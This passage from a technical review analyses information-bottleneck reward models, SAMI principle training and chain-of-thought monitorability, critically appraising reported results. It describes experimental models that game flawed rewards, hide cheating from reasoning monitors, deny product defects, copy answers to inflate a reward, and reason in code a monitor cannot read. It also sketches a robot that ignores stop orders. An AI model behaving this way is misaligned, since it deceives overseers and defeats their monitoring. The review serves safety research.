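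*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four base models. The 6.2-point gain on TruthfulQA was with Llama2-7B. The gain was 2.5 points with Mistral-7B, 1.4 with Llama3-8B, and 0.6 with Qwen2.5-7B, which had the best ordinary reward model. The bottleneck may help less with stronger base models.

### Hacked responses as outliers

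Both papers also use the code to detect reward hacking. They compare the codes of the policy's responses with those of the starting model's responses and find that hacked responses lie far from the rest. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of hacking.

The 2024 version of the index sorts the policy's responses into clusters and measures the distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response of the starting model. It then weights each distance by the size of the cluster and adds them up. In training against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

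The 2025 version replaces ordinary distance with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √[(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)],

where m and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the starting model's codes. It measures distance in standard deviations. A shift of 3 units counts as 0.3 in a direction where normal responses have a standard deviation of 10, but as 3 where they have a standard deviation of 1. If the codes follow a bell curve in every direction, D² has a known distribution. For a code of 128 numbers, D² averages 128, and only 1% of normal responses exceed about 168. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses beyond such a threshold. It stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when hacking set in.

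Miao and colleagues found the pattern with all four base models on 15 data sets. However, GPT-4 decided which responses were hacked, based on severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. Flattery and confident falsehoods were not among these signs, so the results don't show that the method would detect them. The test also measures how unfamiliar a response is, not how bad it is. A policy that learned to solve a new kind of problem might produce outliers, while padding would go unnoticed if the starting model already padded its answers.

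### Penalising outliers during training

The extension also trains the policy to avoid outliers. It subtracts a multiple of the distance from the reward, so the policy maximises

r(x) − γ D(s).

Miao and colleagues call this IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularisation. IBL penalises the policy only for changes that alter the code, whereas an ordinary KL penalty also penalises changes in wording that leave the meaning the same.

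The next table shows wins and losses on harmlessness prompts, where hacking was most common:

| Base model | InfoRM alone against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | InfoRM with IBL against the same opponent | InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
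| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

InfoRM alone lost more often than it won with two of the four models, so policy training still needed a penalty even with a better reward model. The 2024 results were much more favourable, with 44.3% wins and 11.4% losses. The 2025 paper reports nearly identical figures for a setting where hacking is less likely because there are two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. These figures appear to come from the earlier experiment, so they should not count as a replication.

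IBL's lead over the KL penalty was small on these prompts but large on helpfulness prompts, where IBL won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%. IBL also produced the lowest MOP values, but this is weak evidence because IBL trains the policy to reduce the same distance that MOP uses.

Miao and colleagues justify IBL as a form of pessimism. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, and the comparisons determine the weights only to within some margin of error. The lowest score that any plausible weights would give a response is the estimated score minus a multiple of D(s). The derivation assumes that the score is linear in the code, although g is a nonlinear network. It also assumes that the codes of two compared responses are independent, although both include the same prompt. It covers only the uncertainty from having too few comparisons. If raters consistently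 reward the wrong thing, more data will narrow the margin of error around the wrong weights.

### When raters prefer longer answers

Suppose each comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer is the longer one half the time. Raters choose the correct answer 95% of the time when it is longer, but only 55% of the time when it is shorter. Length alone then provides 1 − h(0.7) = 0.119 bits about a rater's choice. Given which answer is correct, length provides 0.172 bits, so the bottleneck objective favors keeping it.

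An ordinary reward model can fit these raters exactly by giving 1.57 points for being correct and 1.37 for being long:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct and long | 2.94 |
| Correct and short | 1.57 |
| Wrong and long | 1.37 |
| Wrong and short | 0 |

Compression makes this worse. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, a code that distinguishes all of them holds 2 bits per answer and provides 0.360 bits of information about each choice. A code that merges the two middle kinds, correct short answers and wrong long ones, holds only 1.5 bits per answer and provides 0.357 bits about each choice, because raters choose between these two almost at random. With β = 0.1, merging them lowers the total penalty for the two answers by 0.1 and loses less than 0.004 bits of information about the choice. The compressed model then gives both kinds the same score, whereas the ordinary model scores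 the correct one slightly higher. A policy that has written a short wrong answer can therefore gain as much by padding it as by correcting it.

A real code is continuous and noisy, so the merging would be gradual, but the objective still favors it. Compression removes information that doesn't help predict the labels, so it doesn't filter out raters' consistent errors, which do help predict them.

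Both papers nevertheless present length as an example of successful filtering, arguing that raters want detail and that length merely accompanies it. If so, length adds no information about the rater's choice once the code contains the amount of detail, and the bottleneck can drop it without loss. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model. But adding IBL, which doesn't change the reward model, shortened them further, so the shorter responses may come partly from staying close to the starting model. A more direct test would compare how the two reward models score pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

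### Choosing how much to compress

Too little compression leaves irrelevant features in the code, and too much removes features that raters care about. In the 2024 paper, the policy did best on harmlessness prompts with β = 0.1 and a code of 128 numbers. The recommended β in the extension is also 0.1. MOP rose sharply late in training with smaller values, but not at 0.1 or above.

Using MOP to choose β is risky if each setting's MOP is measured in that setting's own code. With a very large β, the encoder would give every answer the same distribution of codes. MOP would then be low even for hacked answers, because their codes would look the same as those of normal answers. Someone tuning β should also check that the reward model still predicts choices well, and should compare the policies' answers using a judge that has no access to the code.

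In both papers, the method's own designers tested it, and they trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's verdicts depended on how they worded its instructions, and that their monitor reacts with some delay. Independent tests would be most informative if they used larger models, human judges, and raters whose biases are known in advance.

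### Policies that pay for information

A bottleneck can also limit the policy. InfoBot, by Goyal and colleagues (2018), penalises I(A;G|S), the information that an agent's actions carry about its goal, given the state. In a maze, the agent can walk down a corridor in the same way whatever its goal and consult the goal only at junctions. Goyal and colleagues hoped that the agent would learn habits that transfer to new goals and would explore by looking for junctions. Strouse and colleagues penalised the same quantity to make Alice conceal her intentions, so people may also find it harder to infer the intentions of an agent trained this way.

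*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) limits how much information a policy takes from its observations. It replaces the fixed prior with a forecast of the next code, based on the previous code and action, so the agent is penalised only for information it failed to predict. The penalty favours predictable routes, and an agent that relies on its forecasts should cope better when a sensor briefly fails.

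Such limits could make an agent ignore rare but vital information. Suppose that at one step in a thousand, a person orders a robot to stop, and the robot has no other reason to attend to the person. If the robot obeys, its actions carry h(0.001) = 0.0114 bits per step about the orders, or 11.4 bits for each order. If the objective subtracts λ points of reward per bit, obeying is worthwhile only if the robot loses more than 11.4λ points by ignoring an order. A designer can set the penalty for disobedience high enough, but the robot has to encounter such orders in training to learn from it. Emergencies are also hard to predict, so noticing them incurs some of the largest information penalties for a policy with a forecast.

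## Tying a language model's words to its principles and its actions

InfoRM applies an information objective to the model that scores responses. Researchers also apply such objectives to the language model that writes the responses. Some of these objectives strengthen the link between the principles in a prompt and the response that should follow them. Others strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its final output, which people rely on when they monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

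### Learning to follow written principles

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, propose SAMI, which teaches a language model to follow written principles without human comparisons or example responses. It starts from a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text. Such a model should already associate "be brief" weakly with short responses. SAMI strengthens the association by raising I(Y;C|X), the information between a response Y and a constitution C (a short list of principles), given the query X:

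1. A language model writes a set of principles and their opposites.
2. For each query, the method draws two constitutions from this set.
3. The model in training writes one response under each constitution.
4. The method computes the probability of each response under each constitution.
5. Training makes each response more probable under its own constitution, relative to the alternatives.

Suppose the query is a post to summarise. Real texts have far smaller probabilities than these, but only the ratios matter:

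| Constitution | Short summary, written under "Be brief" | Long summary, written under "Be thorough" |
|---|---|---|
| Be brief | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Be thorough | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The loss compares each number on the diagonal with the average of its column and the average of its row. The short summary earns log₂(0.04/0.03) = 0.42 bits in its column and log₂(0.04/0.025) = 0.68 bits in its row. The long one earns 0.58 and 0.26 bits. The objective is the average of the four, 0.49 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit, the InfoNCE ceiling for two candidates, when each summary is impossible under the other constitution. (Fränken and colleagues report starting values of 1.27 and 1.91 on dialogue queries. Two constitutions can't produce such values, so they must come from a different calculation.)

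Training is very short. The final version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, is only six gradient steps from the pretrained one. Training for too long can make the model write gibberish.

### How well SAMI worked

The table gives SAMI's win rates after three rounds of training, with GPT-4 judging which of two responses better followed a constitution containing the desired principles. Mistral-7B-Instruct is a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained, using the usual methods, to follow instructions.

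| Task | Model trained | Writer of the principles | Against the pretrained model | Against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness queries | Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Harmlessness queries | Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries | Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries | Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
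| Summaries | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The gains over the pretrained models are clear. When asked how to pick a lock, the pretrained Mistral gave instructions, and the trained one recommended a locksmith. The table only weakly supports Fränken and colleagues' conclusion that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning. With 250 queries per figure, the standard error is about 3 points, so a 54% win rate could be chance. On summaries, the trained Mistral-7B lost slightly more often than it won. Mixtral, a larger model, already did slightly better than Mistral-7B-Instruct before SAMI training. The weak writer's principles worked about as well as the strong one's, which suggests that SAMI doesn't need supervision from a more capable model.

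A further test used Llama-3-70B and twenty varied principles for writing summaries, such as "talk like a pirate", with five held out of training. The trained model beat the pretrained one 60% of the time on principles it had trained on and 63% on the held-out ones. When the model could reason before summarising, the figures were 68% and 67%. The similar results on held-out principles suggest that it learned to follow stated principles more closely in general. However, many of these principles concern style, and it is easier to see whether a summary uses emojis than whether it is fair.

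### What the objective leaves to the principles

SAMI raises the score of responses that reveal which constitution produced them. Suppose the model reverses its instructions, writing long summaries when asked to be brief and short ones when asked to be thorough. A long summary can then be more probable under "Be brief" than under "Be thorough". The table could contain the same four numbers, and the objective would again be 0.49 bits, because of the same relabelling invariance as with the swapped buttons.

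In practice, a swap doesn't happen because the pretrained model already has a weak connection between principles and appropriate behaviour, and a few gradient steps strengthen it. Fränken and colleagues therefore list this initial connection as a requirement. If a model initially misinterprets a principle, the same training will strengthen the mistake.

The objective also treats a principle and its opposite alike. Some constitutions in the dialogue experiment supported harmful content, so the training rewarded the model for following those too. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could produce models that follow harmful principles. The training makes a model respond more to its constitution, so whether the model becomes safer depends on who writes the constitution.

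The objective doesn't reward qualities that every response should have. Short and long summaries should both be accurate, for example, so accuracy doesn't help tell them apart. If the model became careless only when asked to be brief, the two kinds of summary would be easier to distinguish, and the score could rise. GPT-4's verdicts provided a check on quality that the objective lacks.

### What reasoning can tell a monitor

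Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before the final output. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this reasoning and warn that the output may be harmful or dishonest. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out when reading the reasoning can help. They write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the property the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They assume Y depends only on X and O.

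Let δ be the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then, with information in nats,

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

This is the same limit as for the gap between two groups' approval rates, so 0.01 bits about cheating allows a gain of at most 11.8 percentage points. The bound does not guarantee any improvement. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of cases after one kind of reasoning and in 35% after another, and the two kinds are equally common. The reasoning carries 0.11 bits about cheating, but "honest" is the best guess after either kind, so δ is zero. The information is still useful, because someone with time to check half the programs could check those that followed the second kind of reasoning and find seven eighths of the cheating.

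Nobody can list in advance every property that a monitor might need to detect. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose to raise I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning carries about the output as a whole. By the chain rule it splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

If the left side is zero, both parts are zero, so information about the output is necessary for monitoring to help. It isn't sufficient, because all of it may lie in the second part, which concerns other features of the output. Suppose a model writes four kinds of program equally often. Each is either honest or a cheat, and each uses either a loop or recursion (a function that calls itself):

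| What the reasoning says | Bits about the program | Bits about cheating | Bits about other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop or recursion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest or cheat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest or cheat, with the two words swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both features, correctly | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows score the same, but a monitor that takes the reasoning at face value gets no information about cheating from the first and is always wrong on the third. Anwar and colleagues show that if training adds information about the output to the reasoning and never removes any, no property becomes harder to monitor and at least one becomes easier. They acknowledge that real training may not work that way.

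A real monitor also falls short of the best possible one, for two reasons. It may wrongly predict which output will follow from the reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also predict the output correctly but fail to recognise it as cheating, which they call elicitation error. Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the model can predict what its own reasoning leads to, but the monitoring then depends on the judgement of the model suspected of cheating.

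The analysis doesn't explain why anyone should read the reasoning instead of the output. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the output always carries at least as much information about Y as the reasoning does. The reasoning's advantage must be that it is easier to interpret. This is a matter of usable information, which Anwar and colleagues acknowledge their theory omits. The theory also omits properties that may not show in the output, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested.

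### A reward computed from sixteen attempts

The training algorithm already has the model answer each prompt 16 times. For attempt i, the estimate compares the probability of the output after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 reasoning texts:

estimate = log₂ π(oᵢ|x,zᵢ) − log₂ [(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|x,zₖ)].

Here π is the probability the model assigns. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 texts, the average is 0.097 and the estimate is 3.05 bits. The estimate is a form of InfoNCE, so it has a maximum, which is 4 bits for 16 texts. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the output's length, multiply it by a constant, cap it and add it to the task reward.

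The estimate depends on variety among the attempts. If all 16 reason soundly to the same answer, that answer is equally likely after any of their reasoning texts, and every attempt scores 0 bits. If half the attempts end in 7 and the other half in −3, each can score 1 bit, although at least half are wrong. The task reward and the cap have to counteract this. When Anwar and colleagues raised the cap in their coding task, the share of correct programs fell.

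### Tests on code and mathematics

Anwar and colleagues trained models on three tasks with a deliberate flaw in the reward:

- In the coding task, the model sees two of the three tests for a program and earns the reward for passing those two. A program can pass them without solving the problem.
- In the mathematics task, the checker accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In the translation task, the model restates a theorem in Lean, a formal language. It earns the reward if the result compiles, even if the meaning is lost.

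In some runs, the model also earned a reward when a monitor that read its reasoning found no sign of cheating. This rewarded the model for concealing its cheating, and it learned to do so on all three tasks. On the mathematics and translation tasks, training on the task reward alone also sharply reduced the monitor's accuracy. So the link between reasoning and output can weaken even if nobody trains against a monitor.

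Adding the information reward to the other two changed this. The coding model, which had already seen examples of cheating, unlearned it, and the mathematics model never took it up. On both tasks the monitor ended about as accurate as after training that used the true labels. Cheating on the translation task fell but didn't disappear. A repeat of that task with a different model, Gemma-4-12B, gave these results at the end of training:

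| Reward | Monitor's accuracy | Cheating | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.1% | 83.2% | 10.4% |
| Task and monitor | 1.9% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Task, monitor and information | 51.4% | 18.4% | 15.2% |

Cheating fell substantially, but it is less certain that monitoring improved. The monitor's accuracy depends on how often the model cheats as well as on how well its reasoning reveals cheating. In the last row, a monitor that always answered "honest" would have been right 81.6% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the real monitor. The figures therefore can't show that the reasoning became easier to monitor, and the same doubt applies to any run in which the model nearly stopped cheating.

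Ratings of the reasoning have a similar weakness, because reasoning can look clear and complete and still be a poor guide to what the model does. A language model scored the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on how easy it was to follow and how completely it covered the steps to the answer. All the models scored above 3.9 for being easy to follow. On the coding task, adding the information reward to the task and monitor rewards raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60. On the mathematics task, coverage was 3.33 with the information reward and 3.27 without it, even though the model trained without it was cheating and deceiving the monitor.

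The results also depend on the quality of the monitor. In one version of the mathematics task, Anwar and colleagues used a different monitor with carefully adjusted instructions. Without the information reward, the model stayed mostly honest in two of three runs and learned to evade the monitor almost completely in the third. With the reward, cheating stayed near zero.

### A separate stage of training

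*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate, with two changes, in a separate training stage without task rewards or feedback from a monitor.

The first directs training at the least informative reasoning. A high average can hide a few cases in which the reasoning reveals nothing, and those may be the ones that matter. Within each group of attempts, the method caps the scores at the level that separates the lowest three quarters from the rest. If four attempts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and the cap is 0.3, raising the best score doesn't increase the reward, but raising the worst one does. In tests on reasoning that earlier training had shortened, this version scored higher than one that raised the average, both on typical reasoning and on the worst of four samples.

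The second change is a penalty on altering what a given reasoning text leads to. For each text, it compares the new probabilities of the outputs with those of the model before this stage, using the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability.

Suppose that after some piece of reasoning, the old model wrote an honest program 90% of the time and a cheating one 10% of the time. If the new model's figures are 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.11. If the new model has reversed the meaning of the text, and its figures are 10% and 90%, the divergence is 7.1. Training discourages such reversals by keeping the average divergence near a budget, which was between 0.2 and 1 in the experiments.

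The penalty allows the model to change its reasoning, so a model that cheats behind innocent-looking reasoning can raise its score in two ways. It can keep cheating and say so in its reasoning, or it can reason honestly and then do the work honestly. The objective doesn't favour either, so the outcome depends on which is easier for the starting model.

### Restoring reasoning after compression

Reasoning costs money to generate, so developers train models to keep it short. This may remove steps that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason briefly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its median reasoning length fell from 881 to 261 tokens. Its monitorability score, which combines the ratings for coverage and ease of reading, fell from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4.

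After the new stage of training, the score was 3.657 and the median length was 384 tokens. This recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. For the worst of four samples per question, it recovered 60.8% of the lost score. However, the original drop was only about a third of a point, and longer reasoning has more room for the missing steps.

A fairer comparison is with a less compressed model. Anwar and colleagues saved one halfway through, and the figures in the last column follow from its published scores. Each cell gives the share of the loss recovered, then the share of the savings kept.

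| Questions | Full compression, then the new stage | Half the compression |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.3% / 80.2% | 44% / 83% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% / 82.2% | 44% / 85% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% / 72.5% | 44% / 76% |

The new stage has an advantage on GPQA, the source of the training questions. On the other two sets, stopping compression early did as well or better by this measure. The method is therefore more useful for repairing an already compressed model than for justifying further compression.

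Compression also reduced accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 58.8%, a larger loss than the "slight negative impact" that *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes. The new stage raised accuracy to 64.2%.

### Catching cheats without false alarms

The next test started from a coding model that had learned to cheat and to conceal it. Anwar and colleagues reported how many cheats the monitor caught and how many other programs it wrongly flagged, which avoids the problem with overall accuracy:

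| Model | Cheating | Correct programs | Cheats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information objective without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information objective with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Out of 1,000 programs, the model trained without the penalty would produce about 107 cheats. The monitor would catch 58 and wrongly flag about 180 other programs, so only a quarter of its warnings would be right. The model trained with the penalty would produce 266 cheats, and the monitor would catch 99 and raise 29 false alarms. More than three quarters of its warnings would then be right, but it would miss 167 cheats instead of 49. The penalty suits a developer who needs working programs and has little time to investigate warnings. If a single missed cheat could do serious damage, the model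 trained without the penalty may be better, although most of its programs failed.

Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the penalty had preserved the meaning of the reasoning. They gave the retrained model's reasoning to the original model and had it write the programs. These programs were correct 47.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the retrained model and 12.0% for the original model using its own reasoning. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from better reasoning, which the original model could already follow.

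A third test used a customer-service model that had learned to deny known product defects. Training with the penalty reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect, and the monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The penalty had a clear drawback here, because training without it eliminated the denials.

The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors that saw only part of a model's reasoning predicted more accurately whether its response would be safe. On one of these sets, HarmBench, a monitor's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, with safe and unsafe responses weighted equally.

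### Copying the output into the reasoning

A model could earn a high information score by writing its output in the reasoning and then repeating it. The reasoning would be ideal by the measures above because it would reveal everything about the output, including whether it cheats. But a monitor would gain nothing over reading the output itself, and the reasoning could omit why the model produced that output.

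Anwar and colleagues found no copying of this kind in their main experiments, perhaps because the models didn't know how the reward worked. They therefore trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Reasoning with at least two copies of the answer | Open attempts to exploit the reward | Information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.0509 |
| States that predictable answers earn more | 55.1% | 0.9% | 0.0642 |
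| Explains the estimate and its weaknesses | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.0578 |

Without the information reward, the figure for copies was 0.6% with the ordinary prompt and 2.0% with the last one. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward, and that the differences in the estimate aren't meaningful. The results in the table suggest more caution, because copying became much more common once the model was told what earned the reward, and the estimate was up to 26% higher. A language model judged whether the exploitation was intentional, so the low figures for open attempts may miss a habit that the tested model never mentions. However, the reasoning still scored at least 3.5 out of 4 for coverage, so the copies had not replaced it.

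Anwar and colleagues also argue that copying gains little because the estimate compares each output with the reasoning from other attempts. If all 16 attempts give the same answer, repeating it in every attempt's reasoning leaves the estimate at zero. This argument holds for questions with one short answer but is weaker for programs, because 16 attempts will usually produce 16 different programs, and a draft in the reasoning would make each program predictable from its own reasoning but not from the others'. The test on GPQA therefore doesn't settle whether copying gains little for code.

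### Reasoning that only the model can read

The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code can score as highly as reasoning in plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for reasoning that misled a monitor, then ran the training five times with the information reward added. In one run, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor. In three, it concealed its reasoning to some extent. In the remaining run, the monitor could hardly follow the reasoning at all, and the information estimate was by far the highest of the five.

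The model in that run also lost most of its ability to solve the equations, which Anwar and colleagues take as a sign that current models struggle to reason in code. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model was small, and a more capable one might keep its accuracy.

One remedy would be to compute the estimate from another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's. A private code would then earn no reward, because the other model couldn't use it to predict the output. Anwar and colleagues suggested this but did not try it, and they expected the objective to be harder to estimate and optimise. Training would also depend on one particular reader, and the model might learn to satisfy only that reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* avoids monitor feedback for this reason and relies on the χ² penalty to discourage new codes.

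The penalty compares the model with its own starting point, so it also preserves any private meanings the starting model gave to its reasoning. If the starting model already tends to cheat after some harmless-looking phrase, training can make that phrase more common without increasing the penalty.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three aims for its method: better monitoring in the worst cases, little change in useful behaviour, and no increase in the model's ability to manipulate its reasoning to evade monitors. It states that no training objective can guarantee the third. As a partial check, Anwar and colleagues told models to obey restrictions on how they reason. The original GPT-OSS-120B complied 3.2% of the time, and the compressed model complied 6.1% of the time after an adjustment for its shorter reasoning. The new stage caused no clear further increase, leaving the rate at 6.0%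 or 7.0%, depending on the budget. But the check measures whether a model can control its reasoning when openly asked to, and a model that wanted to avoid detection would have to do this without being asked.
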